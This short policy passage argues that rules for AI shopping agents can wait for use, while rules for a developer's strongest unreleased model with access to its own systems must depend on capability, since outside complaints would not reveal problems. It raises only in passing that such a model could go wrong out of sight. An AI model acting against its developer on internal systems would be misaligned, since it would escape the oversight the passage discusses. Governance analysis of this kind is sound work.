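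It makes sense for rules on shopping agents to be triggered by use. A mistaken order is cheap, easy to notice and usually possible to return, so a legislature can wait to see which form becomes common. Waiting won't work when a developer gives its strongest unreleased model access to the company's own computer systems, because customers' complaints will never reveal what is going wrong. A rule for that case has to apply before anyone outside the company uses the model, so it has to depend on what the model can do.
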